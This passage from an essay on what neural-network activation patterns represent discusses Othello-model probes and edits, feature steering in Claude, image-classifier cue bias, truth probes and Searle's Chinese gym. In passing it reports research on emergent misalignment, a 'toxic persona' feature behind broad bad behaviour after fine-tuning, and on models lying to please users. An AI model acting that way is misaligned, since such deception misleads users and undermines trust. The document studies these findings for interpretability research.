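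To find out whether the model used this information, they edited it:

1. Run the model on an unfinished game as far as the fourth layer, and use the probe to read the board from the pattern for the latest move.
2. Choose one square, such as E6, and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. The rest of the target board stays the same.
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and adjust the pattern x instead, with x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x. Here L is the probe's error relative to the target board and α is the size of the step. Repeat until the probe reports a black disc on E6.
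4. Pass the new pattern to the next layer. That layer also draws on the patterns for earlier moves, which nobody has edited, so it may partly restore the white disc. Edit the pattern again, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Count the errors. If the edited board has N legal moves, take the model's N most probable moves and add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them.

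For example, if there are ten legal moves and the model's top ten include nine of them, the count is two.

In 1,000 cases where legal play could have produced the edited board, the average count fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the edited board, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially impressive because the model can't have memorized which moves followed a board that never occurs.

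The experiment is also hard to describe in terms of relays. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the last move. Changing E6 can make some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the other squares. The pattern for E6 therefore has no fixed list of effects, and its effects are the ones we would expect if it were part of a model of the board.

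By Harding's criteria, the edits are good evidence that the model uses the pattern. They also create a kind of misrepresentation, since the edited pattern doesn't match the actual game and the model's predictions are wrong in the corresponding way. But they don't show that the mistakes the model makes without edits come from misrepresenting the board. To test that, we would have to find games in which the model errs, edit its patterns to represent the true board, and see whether the errors disappear.

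The model's illegal moves are suitable mistakes to test. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. A detector based on how far the activation pattern moves between turns identified illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, where chance is 0.5. Cao and colleagues left the cause of the illegal moves to future work.

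### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes was a weak point in the original study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe with a hidden layer might itself compute the board state instead of extracting it from the model.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, whether each disc was black or white. New probes trained to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white.

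The difference arises because a linear probe can't compute a disc's color from who owns it and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. A network without a hidden layer can't compute "p or q but not both" for the same reason.

The new probes also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the pattern at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

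*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a stricter baseline, the accuracy one could get by predicting the board from where players had placed their discs and ignoring every later change of colour. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy gives no evidence that the model tracks colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This is strong evidence for the later description, that the patterns carry "mine" and "yours", and it shows that a researcher can find a real association and label it with the wrong property.

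### Later doubts about the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account of the model, in which it updates its representation of the board and then uses this to predict the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. They suggested that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use the representation alongside some other method.

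In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained model carries over to new tasks. They gave each state, such as an Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few labelled examples and examined its predictions for the rest. A model biased towards sorting games by their boards should give the same prediction for two games that have reached the same board, and often different predictions for games that have reached different boards. They found that Othello models were instead biased towards sorting games by their legal next moves, which can be the same for two different boards.

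This is a good reason not to say that the model uses the board as its basic description of every game, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the model uses the board to find legal moves. Further training may draw on whatever is easiest to read near the output, where the model has already turned the board into a set of moves. Vafa and colleagues are right that a probe can't show which of several readable properties a model uses, but the editing experiments did not rely on probes alone.

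The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained another model on about 112,000 championship games, and its top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa's group had earlier found that a championship-trained model could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both led to the same board. The best evidence that an Othello model represents the board comes from one trained on far more games, with random play, so we should be careful about saying this of "the Othello model" in general.

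Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and find that the models learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. Their results make it less likely that the finding depends on one architecture, but the similarity of the features is not evidence that the models use them.

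### Removing information

A more direct way to test whether the network uses information is to remove it. One method, iterative null space projection, starts with a linear probe for a property and deletes the part of each activation pattern that lies along the probe's direction. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the pattern is (2, 1). The pattern's position along the direction is (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose position along the direction is 0. The probe now gives the same output for every pattern. Researchers then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until linear probes can no longer detect the property.

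Yanai Elazar and colleagues called their use of this method "amnesic probing". They removed several grammatical properties from BERT's patterns and measured how well it could still predict words. Probes could find where phrases began and ended, but removing this information barely changed the predictions. Removing information about parts of speech made them much worse, even compared with removing the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could read a property was therefore a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

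Harding points out two problems with the method. It removes only what a linear probe can read, so a later layer might still recover the property nonlinearly, and a small effect doesn't prove that the model never used the property. The method can also remove information about other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted one, so a large effect may be due to losing that information. Comparison with random directions only partly addresses the second problem, because random directions are less likely to overlap with a related property than the deleted direction is.

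*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found signs of unused information without removing any from the model. It describes attacks designed to make a model trained on a board game play illegal moves. Many of these moves were also illegal on the board that a probe recovered from the model's activation patterns. The probe matched the true state of the game better than the model's predictions did. Training the model together with a probe, which was meant to improve its encoding of the board, barely made its moves more legal. The paper concludes that the recovered board has only a weak causal link to the model's predictions.

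In these cases, the model's activation pattern may have matched the board even though its move was wrong. If so, correcting the pattern would not fix the move. Together with the failure of joint training, this suggests that a board readable from the activations plays a much smaller part in this model than in the one Li and colleagues edited. The model may still use the board to some extent, since a person can also see a board correctly and misapply the rules.

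### Editing concepts in large language models

The same kind of experiment is possible with features that sparse autoencoders find in large language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and its strongest activations occurred only when the input referred to or showed the bridge. When researchers amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in response to almost any prompt. For example, it named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

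As Beckmann and Queloz say, this confirms that the feature has causal effects. But a direction that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more probable would have had much the same effect. They also mention doubts about sparse autoencoders, whose features sometimes reflect statistical artefacts or fail to generalize.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active before it answered, although the question didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Features that only promoted the word "California" would have produced "California". The later layers evidently used the state to find its capital, so the effect depended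 on what the features were supposed to be about.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow field made it behave badly in other fields too, and that this was associated with a "toxic persona" feature. Adding the feature to the original model produced similar behaviour, and subtracting it from the retrained model reduced the behaviour. Together, these results are better evidence that the network uses the feature than amplification alone would be. They are less useful for identifying the feature's content, because many different descriptions of it would lead us to expect bad behaviour.

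### How an intervention can mislead

Editing an activation can produce an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally. Suppose a hidden unit's activation, a, is 1 if a text mentions a bridge and 0 otherwise. The unit connects only to a later unit that computes max(0, a − 3), which is 0 whether or not the text mentions a bridge. But if a researcher raises a to 5, the later unit rises to 2 and the output may change. She might conclude that the network uses information about bridges, although the first unit doesn't affect the output for any text.

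Harding warns that edits can push a pattern too far from its usual values and cause strange behaviour, and that the effect may grow through more layers. Keeping the edited values within the range that ordinary inputs produce would prevent the mistake about bridges. The worry is less serious for the Othello edits, even those with impossible boards, because a network disrupted in this way would be very unlikely to keep predicting legal moves for the edited board.

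Later layers can also hide a real effect, for instance if a back-up mechanism restores the original information. Editing several layers makes this less likely, but an edit near the output might change the predicted moves directly instead of changing a board that the model then uses. *MetaOthello* (2026), which edited every layer of models trained on variants of the game, notes that this "may over-intervene". Li and colleagues' method has the same weakness in its last steps.

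*MetaOthello* also found that directions from a probe for ordinary Othello changed the boards of another variant almost as well as that variant's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore shows that its direction overlaps with something the network uses, but not that the two match exactly.

Some researchers avoid artificial values by copying in a pattern that the network produced for another input. For example, if two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular, copying in the second sentence's pattern should change only that. Harding objects that this assumes the network represented the second sentence correctly, which is part of what we want to find out.

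The hardest mistake to avoid is changing the information about a second property along with the first. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties too, and penalizing any edit that alters their readings. But when two properties were closely correlated in the training data, it may be impossible to change the information about only one of them. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the pattern represents.

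## Which of several coinciding properties a pattern is about

Even if two properties always occurred together in training, an experimenter can often produce new inputs that have only one of them. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives the example of a network that learns to tell camels from cows using photographs in which every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. New photographs of a cow on sand or a camel on grass can show whether a hidden pattern responds to the animal or the ground.

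A pattern may still be about a different property from the one it follows. Suppose a man who recognizes his neighbour from a distance by her red coat waves at a stranger in a similar coat. He is responding to the coat, but his mistake is about who is wearing it. Similarly, when a network classifies a cow on sand as a camel, the pattern behind that output might be incorrectly representing a camel or correctly representing sand. To decide which, we also need to know what determined the training targets and how the rest of the network uses the pattern.

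### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Elephants have a distinctive shape and distinctive skin, so a network could learn to recognize them by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which redraws one picture in the texture of another. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, from pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. People and the networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

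When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Texture is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A modified network that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches included the correct category in its top five predictions 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues therefore gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. So the preference for texture came largely from the training data rather than the network's design.

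Later researchers have questioned how strong the preference for texture was. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer put the texture in the background as well as on the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already found that ResNet-50's preference rose steadily as more of the textured background became visible.

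Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, whereas people kept 76%. With a more modern training procedure, ResNet-50 kept 62%. On this evidence, the network relied mainly on the shapes of parts.

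The usual score also doesn't show how often a network recognizes either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that gets the shape right for 8% of images and the texture for 2% has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained networks of ResNet-50's general type choose from all the categories, the networks named the shape in only 4% of Geirhos and colleagues' images and the texture in 21%. On new images that showed shape or texture more cleanly, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on Geirhos and colleagues' images.

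More recent models rely on shape more. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on very large image collections. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023 and 2024 that answer questions about pictures. Most followed the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's figure from 49% to 72%. Its image-processing layers must therefore have carried information about both properties, so it is a mistake to ask which one the layers as a whole were about.

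Different patterns in the same network can also have different contents. When a network classifies the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, its answer is wrong by the standard of its training, because people labelled the training photographs "elephant" when they showed elephants. A pattern in an earlier layer that responds to wrinkled grey skin could be correct about the same image. If researchers changed that pattern to one typical of fur and the answer became "cat", this would support the view that the earlier pattern is about skin. The results of Burgert and colleagues suggest that the output is about the animal rather than its skin. If several cues can each lead to the answer "elephant", the best explanation of what they have in common is that they usually come from elephants.

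### Backgrounds

The case of the camels and the cows has a close counterpart in real photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone classified 40–50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% by chance. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found a background that made a network trained on ordinary pictures name the background's category instead of the object's.

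When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15%, and it did much better on objects in the wrong setting. As with the randomly painted pictures, removing a coincidence from the training data changed which property the network relied on.

Models still depend on background. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 models on objects placed in increasingly unsuitable scenes. Every model became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and the least suitable scenes. Given only the background, six representative models chose the correct category out of 1,000 on average 13.3% of the time. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on similar coincidences.

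Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one model, a transformer that divides a picture into patches and gathers information from them into a single vector for the final answer. In some of its errors, the patterns for many patches indicated the object, but the final vector didn't. A simple method that went back to the patches corrected enough of these errors to raise accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. In such cases, the model did represent the object in its patch patterns, and the mistake arose when later layers combined them with the background.

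### Probes for truth

True statements also tend to resemble what people write, express what most people believe, and pair things that often occur together in text. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might detect any of these properties.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for truth without using labels. Their probe gives a probability to a statement, p⁺, and to its negation, p⁻. Training reduces

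[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving both 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) says such results show that models internally represent whether something is true even when they answer incorrectly.

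However, the formula has no term for truth. Consider "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A probe that follows truth might give this statement 0.95 and its negation 0.05, while one that follows a popular mistake might give them 0.05 and 0.95. The loss is 0.0025 in both cases. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made this kind of objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They also found that both Burns's method and another that used labels failed to generalize in basic ways. For example, probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it.

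To see how a probe could fail in this way, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if the city and the country in a sentence belong together and −1 if they don't, and the second is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

| Statement | True? | Pattern | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | (−1, 1) | −2 |
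| Paris is not in France | no | (1, 1) | 2 |

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced the mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average pattern for false statements from the average for true ones. Applied to only the first two rows, it gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). The last column gives each pattern's reading along this direction. The probe is right about the first two statements and wrong about the other two.

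*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this reversal in a real model. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on new statements of the same type from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, where chance is 0.5. They almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones, as if they detected whether the things in the sentence belonged together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on negated statements too.

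The early layers' patterns for "Paris is not in Spain" may be about whether the city and the country belong together. If so, the patterns were correct, and later layers could combine them with the word "not" to compute whether the statement is true. It would be odd to conclude instead that the early layers misrepresented the statement as false. Researchers could test the first reading by changing the early pattern for a negated sentence from "belong together" to "don't belong together". If the later layers then treated the sentence as true, they would be using the pattern as this reading predicts.

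Marks and Tegmark found better evidence that activation patterns are about truth by training probes on both affirmative and negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* compares their published results with the accuracy a classifier can reach from wording alone. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities correctly classified 96% of negated statements about Spanish translations for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and 99% for the one with 70 billion. A classifier using only the wording scored 50%, which is chance.

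The results were much worse when the probes were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. Accuracy was 7% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. A classifier that used only the wording got every statement wrong, as it would if it had learned to label a statement true when the bigger number comes first. The smaller model's probe may have relied on something similar.

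Marks and Tegmark also changed activation patterns along the direction they had found, which made the models treat some false statements as true and some true ones as false. So the models use something close to that direction, but it could still represent plausibility rather than truth. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes only to tell likely text from unlikely text, using passages that stated no facts, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes trained on centroids, a quantity computed from part of a layer, generalized better than probes trained on activation patterns. The paper concludes that centroids capture when a model outputs a truthful statement. But we might expect the same result if both probes detected plausibility, since true statements tend to be more plausible than false ones.

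*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain why the evidence has been mixed. It tested probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, and on several kinds of lying. Most probes generalized well between kinds of truth but failed on some kinds of lying, including lies told to please the user. The paper concludes that models have some directions for truth in general and others for truth in a particular domain. This is more plausible than models having a single truth direction or none. Anyone who reports a truth direction should therefore say how general it is and test it on true statements that most people think are false.

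### Orbits without the law of gravity

In the study that cast doubt on the Othello board, Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicts planets' movements has learned what causes them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

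The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict the forces on the planets, then searched for simple formulas that matched its predictions. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the model had not developed a bias towards Newtonian mechanics.

It is more natural to say that the hidden patterns were correct about the shapes of the orbits than that they were wrong about the forces, because the original training gave the model no standard for representing force. Its targets were positions, which a model can predict without representing what causes the motion. For example, if a planet on a circular orbit was at 0 degrees and then at 10, a model can predict that it will next be at 20 by repeating the last turn. The planets' real paths are usually ellipses,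 which need a more complicated rule, but Kepler described those paths decades before Newton explained them.

The test was also demanding in one respect, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and training on paths gave the model little reason to represent that mass. If two planets start at the same place with the same velocity and one is twice as heavy, the force on it is twice as great, but both follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. Testing the model's predictions of acceleration, which hardly depends on the planet's mass, would be fairer. The difficulty with mass doesn't explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong.

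A better way to separate the two contents would be to knock a planet off course partway through a sequence. A model that represents gravity could predict the new path from the planet's latest positions. A model that relies on the shape of the whole orbit should keep predicting something like the old path until the sequence includes enough of the new one. If the model did neither, the result would be hard to interpret, because the training data included no planets knocked off course.

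### The world or the report of it

The image classifiers received photographs of elephants as pixels, and a language model receives facts about Paris as text. Even if a pattern responds to elephants and not their skin, it could be about the pixels that elephants produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that giving a model images doesn't settle what the pattern is about, because what a model's states represent also depends on what its training selected them for.

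Karen Neander proposed a rule for choosing between near and distant causes. If a system has the function of responding to one thing by responding to another, its state represents the first. The photograph network responds to people by responding to pixels, not the other way around, so its pattern is about people. The rule is sensible, but it applies only once we have established that the system has the function of responding to the distant thing, which is disputed for models trained to predict text.

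Suppose a newspaper's weather reports sometimes differ from the facts because it prints "rain" every Monday out of habit. On other days it reports the weather correctly. Over 70 days, including ten Mondays, it rains on 21 days, three of them Mondays, so the paper prints "rain" on 28 days. A network learns to predict this word from the date and the rest of the paper, which mentions cancelled matches and flooded roads. Its output should be "rain" on all 28 days, since training rewards it for matching the paper.

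A pattern in the network's hidden layer could still follow the weather. The network might have one pattern that is active on the 21 wet days and another that is active on the ten Mondays, and output "rain" if either is active. If the first pattern is inactive on the seven dry Mondays, it doesn't follow the report, although training kept it only because it helped predict the report. The best explanation of why it helps is that rain is one of the causes of what the paper prints, so the pattern is plausibly about rain.

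This example shows how training on text alone could produce a pattern about the world, but it doesn't show that language models have such patterns. It also depends on the paper making mistakes. If the paper always reported the weather correctly, the pattern would follow both the rain and the report, and researchers would have to invent new cases where the two differ.

### Unicorns

A pattern can't correlate with unicorns, because unicorns don't exist. Christiansen and Chater argue that this is a problem for every correlational semantics, since unicorns and phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning released) have never caused an internal state. Harnad suggested an even harder case, the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone looks at it or points a measuring instrument at it. No sensor's readings could correlate with it even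 if it existed.

Teleosemantics has a similar difficulty with unicorns, because no unicorn has ever affected a network's training. An image classifier could learn from thousands of drawings labelled "unicorn", and one of its activation patterns could reliably occur when it is shown such drawings. If a pattern is about elephants when elephants caused the labels, this pattern would seem to be about drawings of unicorns rather than unicorns.

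Harnad's answer is that such contents are made up of other contents. Christiansen and Chater know of no other answer for a correlational theory. If "horse" and "horn" get their meanings from real horses and horns, "unicorn" can mean a horse with a horn. Harnad's "peekaboo unicorn" also requires the meanings of "vanish", "trace", "measure" and a few other words.

Christiansen and Chater object that this commits the theory to far too many definitions. If a meaningful word has no definition, the theory implies that it must get its meaning from things that exist. We could then discover what exists just by finding out which words have definitions, which is absurd. To avoid this, the theory would have to hold that every word has a definition, and they know of nobody who has claimed that. They add that most psychologists who study concepts doubt that ordinary words have definitions at all.

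A correlational theorist could avoid the absurd conclusion by saying that a word with neither a definition nor anything it applies to has no meaning, even if we think it does. We then couldn't infer what exists from a list of undefined words, because we wouldn't know which of them were meaningful. But the awkward result is that if "phlogiston" had lacked a definition, chemists would not have known whether they were talking sense until they had found out whether phlogiston existed.

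A more promising reply is that contents can combine without forming a definition. A language model may be trained on thousands of sentences that connect unicorns with horses, horns, forests and fairy tales, with no sentence giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a unicorn. Its pattern for "unicorn" might include directions for several of these things. Researchers could remove the "horn" direction and check whether the model then treats unicorns as ordinary horses.

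But adding directions together doesn't specify how the things they represent are related. If the pattern for a unicorn were simply the "horse" direction plus the "horn" direction, it would fit a horse standing next to a detached horn equally well. A network would need some way to represent that the horn is on the horse's head. Any doubts about what the parts represent would also apply to the combined pattern. If the "horse" direction is only about the word "horse", combining it with other directions can't make it about animals.

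### Contents without human names

These tests compare properties that people thought of in advance. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if language models and similar systems have content, some or all of it may not match any human concept. These systems have very different learning histories from ours and succeed by different standards, so the distinctions useful to them may not be useful to us.

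There is good evidence that networks can use real regularities that people don't notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen category, then relabelled the photographs with those categories. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, because a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog. But a new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63% of unaltered photographs in ten categories. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that correlate with the categories in unaltered photographs too.

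A network that relied on such a pattern would be following a property that we have no word for but that usually indicates the right animal, rather than making a mistake about fur or ears. As with texture and shape, we could ask whether its hidden layer represented that property or the animal, but the question would be harder to investigate, because researchers can't easily make a picture that has a property they can't see.

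A pattern can have a precise, testable content even if no word names it. No ordinary word describes what the first hidden unit in the horse network responds to, but its weights specify it exactly: twice the value for hooves, minus the value for swimming, minus three times the value for fangs, plus 0.5. In a large network, such a description might be far too long for anyone to understand. Researchers might then be able to predict when a pattern will occur, and even show that the network uses it, but still be unable to say what it is about.

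## Objections to deriving content from learned associations at all

Suppose an activation pattern in an Othello model passed every test for being about the disc on E6. Some philosophers would still deny that it was about the disc, even if they accepted every measurement. Some think that relations to outside things never supply content, or supply it only for conscious beings or language users. Others think that calling the pattern a representation adds nothing to the explanation of how the model works.

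### The Chinese gym

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, extends his Chinese Room argument, in which one man follows a rulebook for symbols, to connectionist networks. He imagines a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. With suitable adjustments, the gym answers questions in Chinese correctly. None of the men knows any Chinese, and Searle thinks the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

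Three people could run the horse network by hand. Two would compute the hidden units' activations for a horse, 0.82 and 0.27, and the third would use these numbers to compute the output, 0.63. None of them would need to know that the numbers have anything to do with horses.

Searle also has an argument that relies less on intuitions about the gym. A machine that works one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel machine can. If the man in the room does the same computation as the gym and doesn't understand Chinese by doing it, then the gym doesn't either.

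Paul Churchland and the philosopher Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of the magazine with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They point out that no neuron understands English, although a whole brain does, so it is irrelevant that no man in the gym understands Chinese. They calculate that a gym with one person for each connection in a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They think that if such a system copied the brain's connections faithfully, we should assume it could think. Searle accepts that a very large gym might have mental features that its members lack, but says this would have nothing to do with computation.

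The main dispute is over Searle's premise that syntax, the manipulation of symbols by their form, isn't enough for semantics. The Churchlands say he assumes what he needs to prove. They compare him to someone in the 1860s who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but at a frequency far too low to see. Searle replies that magnets have physical effects to investigate, whereas symbols, considered only as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program. He regards his premise as a logical truth and supports it by imagining that the man in the Chinese room treats the characters as chess moves while an onlooker treats them as stock-market predictions.

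Like the repair firm, this example shows that the operations alone don't determine what the symbols are about. This is compatible with the association view, on which content also depends on what a pattern is associated with and why training produced it. Searle mentions only in passing the adjustments that made the gym work. If they came from training on the conversations of Chinese speakers, the gym has a history that another gym carrying out the same steps by chance would lack. The states of the two gyms could then differ in content even though both compute the same function.

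Searle can resist this only by denying that relations to outside things matter to the kind of content he has in mind, and he does deny it. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, quotes Searle as saying that he could have exactly the same mental states if he were a brain in a vat, though most of them would be false. No experiment on a network's links with the world could count against his view, since he holds that such links make no difference to this kind of content.

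The brain-in-a-vat example is a problem for a theory that bases content on history only if the brain was always in the vat. If someone put Searle's brain in a vat tonight, its states would still have a lifetime of contact with the world behind them, so the theory could agree that they kept their content. But it is much less obvious that any states of a brain that was always in a vat would be about horses. Chalmers also allows that a complete theory of meaning may need two factors, one internal and one that depends on the environment. The association view could then be right about the environmental factor, whatever the correct account of the internal one.

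### Content above the level of computation

Chalmers thinks networks can escape Searle's argument even if we consider only internal content. In a traditional program, the symbols that the program manipulates are also its representations. A symbol such as ELEPHANT has no relevant internal structure, and the program would work equally well if the label were APPLE. In a network, the computation operates on single units and connections, which connectionists don't expect to represent anything by themselves. The representations are patterns across many units, so they may have meaning even if the individual units and connections don't.

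Chalmers also offers the brain, which follows the laws of physics and still has content, as a counterexample to Searle's premise. This doesn't quite work, because Searle claims only that following rules isn't enough for content. A rule-following system could still have content for another reason. Searle agrees that brains carry out programs, but thinks they have content because of their specific biology.

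Chalmers's more useful reply is that a pattern carries content because of its rich internal structure. He argues that if we exchanged a network's patterns for elephants and dogs, it would stop working properly, and that changing the weights to compensate would interfere with its other representations. We can check this on the horse network, which outputs 0.63 for the horse, 0.30 for the dog and 0.47 for the goldfish. If we exchange the patterns for the horse and the dog, their outputs change places. We can repair this by reversing the signs of the two output weights, which gives the horse 0.70 and the dog 0.37. But the goldfish, whose pattern hasn't changed, now gets 0.53, so the network narrowly classifies it as a horse.

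A pattern's place among the weights and the other patterns therefore matters, but its particular numbers don't. If we swap the two hidden units along with all their weights, the horse's pattern becomes (0.27, 0.82) and every output stays the same. Chalmers admits that the symbols in a traditional program might also get content from how they interact, and calls this the most promising reply on behalf of such programs.

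An experiment like this can confirm that a network depends on its internal structure, but it would have the same result if the horse were an employee of the repair firm. So Chalmers gives a good reason to think that Searle's argument doesn't rule out content in networks, but he doesn't show that learned associations supply that content. He thinks they can't supply the internal content he is discussing.

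### Content and conscious experience

Chalmers notes that Searle counts a state as having content only if it is conscious or could become conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was still presenting the Chinese Room argument in 2010 as one about both consciousness and intentionality. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, among others, have defended "phenomenal intentionality", the view that some content comes from what an experience is like. On the stronger versions, all original content comes from experience in this way.

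The view is attractive because experience seems to determine what is represented in cases where associations leave it open. When you see a horse in a field, it looks to you as if there is a horse there. It doesn't look as if there is either a horse or a cow, or a certain pattern of light on your retina, and nobody has to interpret the experience for you. If original content always depends on experience, then information, training history and use can't be enough for it. The tests would then be evidence that a hidden layer has content only if they were also evidence that the network is conscious.

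A common answer is that perception involves unconscious states with content. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still respond to things there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could point to lights he said he couldn't see and could distinguish an X from an O when asked to guess. A state in his brain evidently carried information about the letter and guided his answer. If an O produced the state that an X normally produced, and he guessed wrong as a result, it is natural to say that the state misrepresented the letter.

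Some researchers think that people with blindsight have very poor conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. Better tests of awareness could help to settle that. But a defender of the experience view could accept that the state was unconscious and say that it only behaved as if it had content. No test of awareness would refute this. If this were right, much of vision science would need rewriting. For example, we judge distance partly by unconsciously comparing the images in our two eyes. If the states involved have no content, we can't explain a misjudged distance by saying that one of them was wrong.

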